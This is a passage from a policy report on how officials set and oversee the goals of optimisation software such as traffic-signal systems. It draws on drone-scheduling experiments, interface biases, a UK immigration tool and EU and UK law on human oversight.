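One group could not change the software's objective function. The other two could choose from five goals: covering as much ground as possible, carrying out searches the participant requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these groups could select only one goal at a time, and the other could select any combination.

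Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The instructions stayed the same throughout one mission, but in the other they received new priorities every five minutes: cover the area, then search two particular parts of it, then track known targets closely, and finally destroy every hostile one.

| Result | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the goals per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
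| People who destroyed a target when the rules forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ratings of their own performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The groups did not differ significantly in how much ground they covered, how many targets they found or destroyed, or how long they tracked them. But the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference, because with about ten people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

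People who could combine goals understood the situation better. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the one-goal group, and reclassified targets better than the fixed group when new intelligence arrived. Neither adjustable screen made people measurably busier. Clare and colleagues think managing the goals kept participants more involved. However, all three groups found more targets in the mission with changing priorities, 11 per cent more overall. The researchers could not tell whether the new instructions guided people or simply reminded them of their aims. A city might get some of the same benefit by regularly reminding its engineers what the council wants from the traffic lights.

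Participants who selected one goal at a time did well when there was only one goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when they were told to look for targets, they found more than either of the other groups. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it. Clare also reported both the better single-goal results and the broken rules in his 2010 thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*. If the three violations had been distributed at random among participants, the chance of all three occurring in this group would have been about 3 per cent. The screen may therefore have contributed, perhaps because people had to keep switching goals to get an acceptable plan and each switch was another opportunity for a mistake.

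The people who could combine goals rated themselves higher than the others did, but they were no more satisfied with the software's plans. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Their better awareness was a gain, because Sterz and colleagues treat such knowledge as a condition of effective oversight. Their confidence is weaker evidence of control, since a city's engineers might say enthusiastically that a new screen gave them more control even if nobody's wait at the crossing had changed.

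### Adjusting towards whose goals

An earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, found that the screen people preferred did not produce the best plans. Six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft, with instructions to destroy the most valuable targets in the least time. On some screens they could adjust the weights on five factors, including risk and distance as well as target value and mission time. They gave their highest rating to the screen with the most control over the weights, and trusted its plans more. But the plans with the best combination of target value and time came from a screen where they could not change the weights.

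When the researchers talked to the participants afterwards, they learned that the participants had decided for themselves how much risk to accept. The participants scored worse on the stated goals at least partly because they were pursuing other goals as well. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who had the right to set the goals. If a council votes to shorten pedestrian waits and an engineer who worries about queues lowers the pedestrian weight, the engineer has used the screen as its designers intended, but the council has lost control. If a councillor overrides a consultant's brief because she worries about queues, that is not a failure, because setting the goals is part of her job.

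Thomer (2007), whose thesis Clare and colleagues cite alongside Forest's paper, was more positive about this kind of software. He found that controls and displays designed to help people judge how far to trust an algorithm significantly affected their trust, the algorithm's performance and, in some cases, the quality of the final plan. Users still needed more information to trust the software appropriately. With so few participants, the disagreement between preference and score may not hold generally, but it is worth checking for.

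Unlike city officials, the participants in these experiments did not have to defend their choices to voters, and the experimenters told them what the priorities were. That makes them more like signal engineers carrying out a policy than councillors choosing one. The pace of Forest's study is closer to a traffic department's than the pace of Clare's is. Each search in Forest's study took 20 to 30 seconds and planning could take 15 minutes, whereas Clare's participants had to deal with messages and targets throughout. Both studies give some reason to think that a screen affects how people work and how confident they feel, but neither shows how a council would settle a disagreement between bus passengers and pedestrians.

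### Distortions in choosing a weight

Clare and colleagues let participants switch goals only on or off because they wanted to avoid *anchoring*. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used this term for people's tendency to start from an initial number and adjust it too little.

At the invented junction, anchoring could determine which plan the software runs. Suppose a councillor thinks that w, the weight on vehicles, should be 0.5, but she moves the slider only halfway there from its starting position. If it starts at 0.8, she stops at 0.65, and the software chooses the plan that makes pedestrians wait 90 seconds. If it starts at 0.2, she stops at 0.35, and they wait 40 seconds.

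An on/off switch removes the starting number but also prevents people from choosing how much one goal should count relative to another. In the MIT experiment, a selected goal had a weight of 1, which was 20 times the 0.05 given to most unselected goals. The designers chose that ratio, and users could not change it. Clare and colleagues suggested that later versions might offer high, medium and low settings, or let people rank the goals.

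Another distortion is *range insensitivity*, giving a goal much the same weight whether the available options differ a lot or a little. Suppose the software rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1. At the invented junction, the 50-second range in pedestrian waits then counts as much as the 30-second range in vehicle delays, so with equal weights one second of a pedestrian's time is worth 0.6 seconds of a driver's. At another junction, vehicle delays cover the same range but pedestrian waits range only from 60 to 70 seconds. Equal weights there make one second of a pedestrian's time worth three seconds of a driver's. An official who believes pedestrians and drivers matter equally might enter 0.5 at both junctions without realising that she has traded their time at very different rates.

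Decision analysts try to prevent this with a technique called *swing weighting*, which includes the range in the question. At the first junction, she would state on the screen whether she would rather cut the pedestrian wait from 90 seconds to 40 or the vehicle delay from 50 seconds to 20, and how strongly she prefers it. This is harder to answer than "How important are pedestrians?", but the answer has a definite meaning.

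*Splitting bias* occurs when dividing a goal into several parts increases the total weight people give it. In the simplest case, somebody gives every item on a list the same weight. If the list contains average delays for cars, buses, freight and pedestrians, each gets 25 per cent, so vehicles get 75 per cent in total. If it contains only vehicles and pedestrians, vehicles get 50 per cent.

At the invented junction, with equal delays for all vehicles, this difference alone changes the plan. The longer list gives these scores, where the lowest wins:

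- A: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 37.5
- B: 0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 70 = 46
- C: 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 = 47.5

The shorter list gives 55 for A, 54 for B and 45 for C. The software therefore chooses A with the longer list and C with the shorter one, so the menu's layout determines whether pedestrians wait 90 seconds or 40. Splitting rows can also favour pedestrians. A list with one row for vehicles and separate rows for children, older people and other pedestrians would give vehicles only 25 per cent of the weight.

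Yunex's press release about Bristol listed six modes that staff can weight, four of them motor vehicles. If FUSION compared the average delay for each mode, equal weights would give motor vehicles two-thirds of the total weight. Similarly, two of the five goals on the MIT screen concerned searching. Someone who selected both, along with tracking, gave searching about two-thirds of the weight, perhaps without intending to.

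If the formula adds up everyone's seconds of delay instead of comparing averages, and weights each second equally, cars, buses and freight contribute the same total whether they occupy one row on the screen or three. But totals favour the largest group, so a few pedestrians at a busy road would count for very little. Choosing between totals and averages is a policy decision, and a councillor might never see it on the screen.

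A city could use a simple test to find out whether its officials are prone to splitting bias. Before buying the software, it could show half of them the list with two rows and the other half the list with four, then compare the total weight each group gives to vehicles. If the four-row group gives vehicles much more weight, the city should be wary of treating either set of numbers as its officials' considered opinion.

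### How the screen describes the result

How an effect is described can also change how important it looks. In London's green man trial, 2,000 pedestrians at an average crossing saved a total of 1.3 hours a day, or about two seconds each. The total sounds more worthwhile, though both figures describe the same change. A preview could show both, along with the longest wait, because a small average saving may include a much larger one for somebody who just misses the green.

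*Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* describes an experiment in which 16 people planned drone deliveries when no plan could satisfy every constraint. The type of mission had the largest effect on which constraints they relaxed. In a search-and-rescue mission, they tried to get medical supplies to as many people as possible, or at least close to them, even if that meant sacrificing drones.

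This was probably good judgement, because losing an aircraft matters less when lives are at stake. At a road junction, though, the same decision can be described in several ways. An official might set a stricter limit on pedestrian waits if the screen is headed "Safer routes to school" than if it is headed "Congestion management", even with the same children and cars at the junction. The experiment did not test a change of heading alone, so this is only a plausible extension of its result.

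### Defaults, presets and hidden options

FUSION's supplier, Yunex, has advertised the system's screens mainly as easier to use. Hamilton of Yunex told Stone that SCOOT could be difficult to configure, and that FUSION would be more visual and easier to change. TfL's feedback helped shape the interface. *Yunex City of Ann Arbor Leads the Way in Transportation Technology* (2025), a press release carried by Informed Infrastructure, announced that Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first North American city to adopt FUSION. Marc Segal of Yunex told ITS International that FUSION's "menus, screens and workflows are intuitive".

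A simpler screen could give smaller cities some of the control that used to require a specialist. But these descriptions come from the supplier, and they concern how easily people can make a change, not whether they understand its effect. With such a screen, an engineer could raise the weight w from 0.60 to 0.65 in ten seconds and more than double the pedestrian wait without knowing it. A useful test would compare how well engineers using the old and new screens predict the effect of a change.

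A screen with plenty of settings can still favour one choice by making it the starting point. When participants in the MIT experiment opened the page for comparing schedules, their own working schedule started out identical to the one the software proposed, though they could change it. The software also turned a button green, made it flash and played a sound whenever it found a plan at least 5 per cent better than the current one.

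"Better" here meant better according to the objective function. If a city's function left out pedestrians, a similar button could flash to recommend a plan that made them wait longer. An engineer might ignore the alert once or twice, but if it kept appearing all afternoon, accepting the plan would be the easiest way to stop it.

*Presets*, or named groups of settings, can help people who find weights hard to think about. Clare and colleagues cite research by Hanson and colleagues, which found that people planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought more about their overall aims than about numerical optimisation. A system called Playbook let people choose from ready-made "plays" for common tasks. It worked in an experiment, though Clare and colleagues thought it might be too limiting in complex and uncertain situations.

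A city could have presets for the school run, a football match or a closed bridge, and engineers could test each one in advance. But a preset's name can hide the trade-off. At the invented junction, a preset called "Balanced" might set w at 0.5 or at 0.65. Both values sound moderate, but one produces the pedestrians' plan and the other produces the drivers'. Printing the expected waits beside the name would make the difference obvious.

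The main screen may not show every option. Suppose the software accepts a limit on pedestrian waits, but only the supplier's staff can enter it. An official who sees only weights would conclude that plan B is unavailable, even though a limit of 75 seconds would select it. Before signing the contract, a city can ask for a list of all settings, including those that ordinary users cannot reach, and decide who should have access to each.

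### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

A form can make one answer take more effort than another. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends immigration cases for staff to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), staff must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will be tempted to approve recommendations without scrutinising them.

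The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that it had no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. It also said that it encouraged staff to reject any they thought inappropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not start any action by itself, because somebody must still enter the case in another system. That extra step may balance some of the effort of writing a reason, though a person could do it without reconsidering whether the recommendation was right.

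The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International reads the training materials as covering deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office says IPIC only helps decide which case a caseworker should look at next. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold information. It did not examine whether the form made staff more likely to agree with the software.

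In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, alleging that "design nudges" encouraged staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, as Computer Weekly reported in *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers whose clients' cases had involved the tool said that officials sometimes accepted its recommendations without giving reasons. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, describes new criticism of IPIC from the Open Rights Group and the Home Office's reply that AI does not replace human decisions.

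None of this shows how much the form changes what staff do. Suppose an officer handles 100 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to write a reason for each rejection. Rejecting five takes 15 minutes of writing, while rejecting 20 takes an hour. An officer who is behind has a clear incentive to reject fewer, but some may write the reasons anyway. The Home Office could measure the effect by asking a randomly chosen group of staff for a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, and comparing that group's rejection rate with everyone else's.

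Asking for reasons only for rejections is defensible because the answers help developers find faults in the software, but then nobody learns from an acceptance that should have been a rejection. A manager who wanted to keep the form short could ask for reasons for every rejection and for a random sample of acceptances.

The same imbalance can affect goals. If a traffic department requires a written case for changing a weight but nothing for keeping it, the supplier's default will tend to stay in place. Writing a two-minute justification either way, once a year, for each of London's roughly 6,400 signal sites would take about 213 hours, or 13 per cent of an engineer's working year. Writing one for each of a dozen kinds of site would take less than half an hour, but would miss junctions where the usual setting was unsuitable.

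Another Home Office system, the border-check database Helios, shows what can happen when staff have no good way to report a problem. Before October 2024, a dedicated team corrected wrong records as staff found them. Helios replaced the old system without a dedicated way to report errors, and the department told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made the wrong records almost impossible to identify. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer make corrections. The Home Office later introduced a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, the department had received more than 6,500 reports and removed about 5,000 incorrect records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

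Helios holds records and does not optimise anything, but a city could make the same mistake when it interprets a lack of objections. Engineers may rarely question the default weights because the weights are good, or because the form for changing them is so tiresome that nobody uses it.

### Previews and contrasting plans

A preview of the consequences addresses several of these problems because it lets an official choose between waiting times instead of abstract numbers. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions*, a study of software for directing groups of vehicles, claims that predictions helped operators understand how one objective affects another. The MIT experiment cannot confirm this because all three groups could ask "what if" and compare the resulting schedule with the current one.

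Earlier research reviewed by Clare and colleagues suggests that the benefit of guiding software may be convenience as much as quality. In one study, people ranked the criteria for an automated search and then adjusted its answer by hand. They needed significantly fewer steps than people using a more manual method, but their results were no better. In experiments on vehicle routing, people who guided the software improved its results, although some were much better at it than others.

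Previews also take time, especially if the controls are awkward. In the MIT experiment, the one-goal group changed its goals more than twice as often as the group that could combine them, apparently because its members had to try one goal after another. An official using a slider with a preview might end up searching the same way. If the screen instead showed several complete plans side by side, such as the three at the invented junction with their waiting times, she could choose plan B directly, even though no weight would select it.

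This approach suits goals that are hard to write down. Clare and colleagues also describe a scheduler that Howe and colleagues built for the US Air Force's satellite control network. It recommended plans even when none satisfied every constraint, and the user picked the best one and corrected its faults. Howe and colleagues argued that it would be hard to write a formula in advance that included everything a person cares about.

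Whoever chooses which plans officials see still has a lot of influence. A supplier could make its favourite look moderate by placing it between two extreme alternatives, or leave out a plan that would make the favourite look poor. For each main group, the city could ask for a plan that serves that group as well as possible. It could also ask for at least one compromise and let officials request other plans. Officials could manage four or five plans for each kind of junction, but four or five for every junction in London would total more than 25,000.

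### Choosing first and recording what happened

Officials could also write down their own preference before the screen shows a recommendation. A councillor might record that nobody should wait more than 75 seconds to cross, then see that the supplier recommends 90. She may still change her mind, but others can see the difference and ask what persuaded her. The MIT experiment did not test this order, because its working schedule started as a copy of the software's proposal. The idea is promising, but a city should try it with some of its officials before requiring it of everyone. A likely drawback is stubbornness, since a councillor who has written down 75 seconds may be reluctant to accept good evidence for 90.

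The screen also has to help people decide where to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system often got wrong. They also wanted a clear explanation of their responsibilities and a chance to discuss the work with colleagues.

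These findings concern how the work felt, so they do not prove that people who check selectively catch more errors. They do suggest that it would help traffic engineers if the software listed junctions where a small change in a weight would switch the plan, such as one with w at 0.62, ahead of those where it would not. The top of the list should also include a few randomly chosen junctions, to catch problems the software cannot detect.

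Keeping a log takes little effort if the software does it automatically. Clare and colleagues recorded everything participants did on the screen, which is how they discovered that two groups with similar mission results had worked very differently. They could not have seen the constant switching between goals, or who had broken the rules, from the final results alone.

For a traffic system, a useful log would record the old and new weights, who made the change and why, the starting value shown on the screen, and the predicted waits. It should also include reviews that left a weight unchanged, so that it shows who was responsible for keeping the default. A few weeks later, the software could add the actual waits. If the preview had predicted 40 seconds at a crossing and people were waiting 60, the next engineer to open the log would know not to rely on the forecast.

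## What law and official guidance require of the official in charge

A council with such a log could find out who had changed a weight and why, but few laws would require it to keep one. Most legal rules on human oversight cover either the safe operation of dangerous systems or decisions about individuals, and a change to a traffic weight often involves neither.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

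The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed oversight rules. It binds cities in the EU, so it does not apply to London or Bristol. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems and are divided between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, such as a city.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

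- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for the deployer, in this case the city. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the city has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. These duties bind the city as an organisation, not the engineer personally.

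Together, the two articles require much more than a person's presence. They cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but neither requires fitting intentions.

The rule on automation bias is the weakest of the five. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual but cannot reduce a benefits officer's caseload. In a European Commission experiment with recruiters and bankers, a warning did not stop them from following discriminatory advice.

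None of the five abilities listed in Article 14 involves choosing a system's goals. An engineer who raises the pedestrian weight because people are waiting too long could reasonably claim to be intervening in the system's operation, which would make the weight a tool of oversight. But even on that reading, Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee the engineer's choice.

### When a traffic system is high-risk

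Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The entry on infrastructure, as reproduced by Springlex, covers "safety components" in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, safety components directly protect the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property.

An optimiser that shortens queues does not sound like a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that merely improve performance, efficiency or cost. However, the draft's examples, which also appear on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, include software very similar to FUSION:

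| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk |
| Gives some road users priority and can tell them how long a light will stay red | High-risk |
| Analyses traffic flow but does not change the lights itself | Not high-risk |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on distributing or shutting off power | High-risk |
| Forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety | Not high-risk |

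The Commission includes the system that gives priority because a malfunction could cause collisions, gridlock or delays to ambulances. A supplier could argue that its software only chooses between safe timings, because separate equipment at the junction prevents conflicting green lights. The draft tells assessors to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm, which supports the supplier's argument about collisions. The argument is weak for ambulance delays, because preventing conflicting green lights doesn't keep an ambulance from getting stuck in a queue.

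For an infrastructure system to count as high-risk, the draft also requires its user to be a *critical entity*, an organisation that a member state has formally identified as essential under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Critical entities don't have to tell suppliers their status, so a resident might be unable to find out whether the oversight duties apply to the lights outside her house. The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI, which a traditional optimiser might not.

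Among a city's other systems, software that assesses people's eligibility for essential benefits is on the list, and a city cannot take it off by adding a human reviewer. The draft states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, though it can help show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task. A system that plans school buses does not obviously match any entry. Software that decides when a public building draws power probably falls outside the list, because it uses electricity rather than supplying it.

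Even when a traffic system is high-risk, the public gets fewer protections than with a benefits system. The Act exempts infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must otherwise carry out, from registration in the EU-wide database, and from the right to an explanation of an individual decision. These exemptions make some sense for a power station, where publishing details could help an attacker, but are harder to justify for a setting that determines how much weight pedestrians get relative to cars.

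### Who is responsible after a change of purpose

A city can take on the supplier's duties without developing a system. Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer counts as a provider if it meets the criteria in Article 25(1). A city would do so, for example, if it substantially modified a high-risk system or changed the purpose of an ordinary system so that it became high-risk.

Suppose a city that is a critical entity buys a tool sold to analyse traffic and recommend signal timings, and its engineers later connect it directly to the lights. Under the Commission's draft examples, this new use would be high-risk, so the city would have to take on the provider's duties, including designing the system so that people can oversee it.

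A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the provider designed the software to favour buses at some junctions and pedestrians at others, a city that changes the weights to switch between them is using the system as intended. The more settings a provider plans for, the more a city can change its policy without substantially modifying the system.

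Article 26 also requires the city to follow the supplier's instructions for use. If the manual gives a permitted range for the pedestrian weight, the city has to stay inside it. The Act would then make the supplier's limit binding, but it has no equivalent rule for a limit chosen by the council.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged. The wording on the competence and authority of overseers is also unchanged in the amended text, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

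One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for technical standards, which suppliers can follow to show that they comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

Public authorities may have even longer to comply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that high-risk systems in use before December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. A city that switches on a high-risk signal system in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before Article 14 applies.

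### Rules on decisions about one person

Data protection law already applies to cities, and it focuses on effects on individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

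European data protection authorities issued joint guidelines that require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, to stop organisations from getting round the word "solely" with a token reviewer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

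The court considered what influenced the outcome rather than who signed the form, which comes close to testing for real authority. A city that buys risk scores for benefit claims cannot rely on an officer's signature if its officers nearly always do what the score suggests. However, the court did not quantify "strongly", and an acceptance rate alone would not settle the question, as the two invented benefits offices showed.

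The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and binds British councils. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The test must take into account how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful involvement. The new rules allow more automation than the old ones, but an organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which predates the Act and also applies to councils, asks reviewers to weigh up the recommendation and consider other relevant factors, and not to apply the recommendation routinely.

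New York State's LOADinG Act, as signed in December 2024, restricted automated decisions by state agencies and required continuing review by trained people who understood the system and could change its decisions. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the Act, mainly to an inventory of the AI that state agencies use and disclosure of tools for employment decisions. Neither version's rules for state agencies would have covered a city's traffic department.

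These laws would help somebody who lost benefits because of a score, but would do little for somebody who waited longer at every crossing on the way to work, because no one made a decision about that person.

### Guidance from the EDPS and the UN

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is more sceptical of human oversight than the legislation is. It describes twelve common assumptions about oversight that are often wrong, for example that operators have the authority to decide, that they know what to do, that explanations improve their judgement, and that oversight can make up for a bad system. The document is not binding and does not interpret the law.

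One of its cases is a Polish employment service that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Article 26 would also have required them to have competence, training, authority and support.

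The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default". If staff depend heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and design its safeguards accordingly. This fits the SCHUFA judgment well. The paper also adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, and gives organisations most of the responsibility for meeting them.

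It deliberately concentrates on oversight in real time, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This focus suits benefits decisions better than traffic lights. Another of its cases, closer to a dispute about goals, is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to standardise grades using schools' past results. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Reviewing one student's grade at a time would not have settled whether a school's history should count at all.

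The UN initiative U4SSC launched a toolbox for cities on 4 November 2026, according to its *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and others can join the testing in 2027. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, led the work with UN-Habitat. The ITU lists the toolbox's main parts as guiding principles, an eight-step cycle for carrying out projects, safeguards that vary with risk, measurement tools and templates.

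According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), officials need enough understanding to question a system, enough time to think and the authority to depart from its output. For high-impact uses, including running critical infrastructure, the UN toolbox recommends a human rights impact assessment, independent review and consultation with the people affected. The article suggests that a traffic controller could supervise adaptive signals and intervene when necessary, but this example covers only the signals' operation, not their goals.

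An earlier UN document, U4SSC's *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (2024), comes closer to addressing goals. It recommends that people determine how a city's AI systems are designed, what their capabilities and constraints are, and when somebody will intervene. A city that followed this would have to decide who sets the constraints. Neither UN document is binding. Testing of the new toolbox is planned for 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it changes what officials do.

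### An engineer lowers the pedestrian weight

Suppose a district has 50 junctions like the invented one with three plans. To reduce queues, an engineer lowers the weight on pedestrians from 0.40 to 0.35 at all of them. The change is within the supplier's permitted range, and the engineer tells nobody. The software switches from the pedestrians' plan to the drivers' plan, and the average wait to cross rises from 40 seconds to 90. If 1,000 people a day cross at each junction, pedestrians across the district spend about 694 more hours a day waiting.

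| Rule | Does it cover the change? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Partly, once the duties apply | A competent overseer, monitoring, and automatic logs for six months |
| AI Act, if the system is not high-risk | No | No oversight duties |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK's new test | No, because nobody has made a decision about an individual | Nothing |
| LOADinG Act | No, because the city is not a state agency | Nothing |
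| Equality duty in Great Britain | Yes | Proper consideration of the effect on groups such as disabled and older people |
| UN toolbox | Only if the city adopts it | Assessment, independent review and consultation for high-impact systems |

In the EU, the AI Act would require the city to keep logs, but it does not specifically require the engineer to record a reason for the new weight. A city that reviewed its weights once a year could by then have deleted the logs from the first six months. If the longer waits led many people to cross against the lights, the city might have to treat this as a safety risk and suspend the system. It would not have that duty if people put up with the longer waits.

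The equality duty in section 149 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 is the strongest binding rule in the table because it applies to how public authorities carry out their functions, whatever technology they use. A council that lengthened waits across a district without considering people who find it hard to stand could lose a legal challenge. The section does not prescribe any form of record, but a council with nothing in writing would struggle to prove that it had considered anyone. The duty gives little protection to a healthy 30-year-old who waits longer, and somebody must notice the change before anyone can challenge it.

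Under section 23 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, a British council must consult the police and give public notice before it establishes, alters or removes a pedestrian crossing. The section does not mention the number that determines how long people wait there, though residents might expect public notice when it changes, since councils must give notice of much smaller things.
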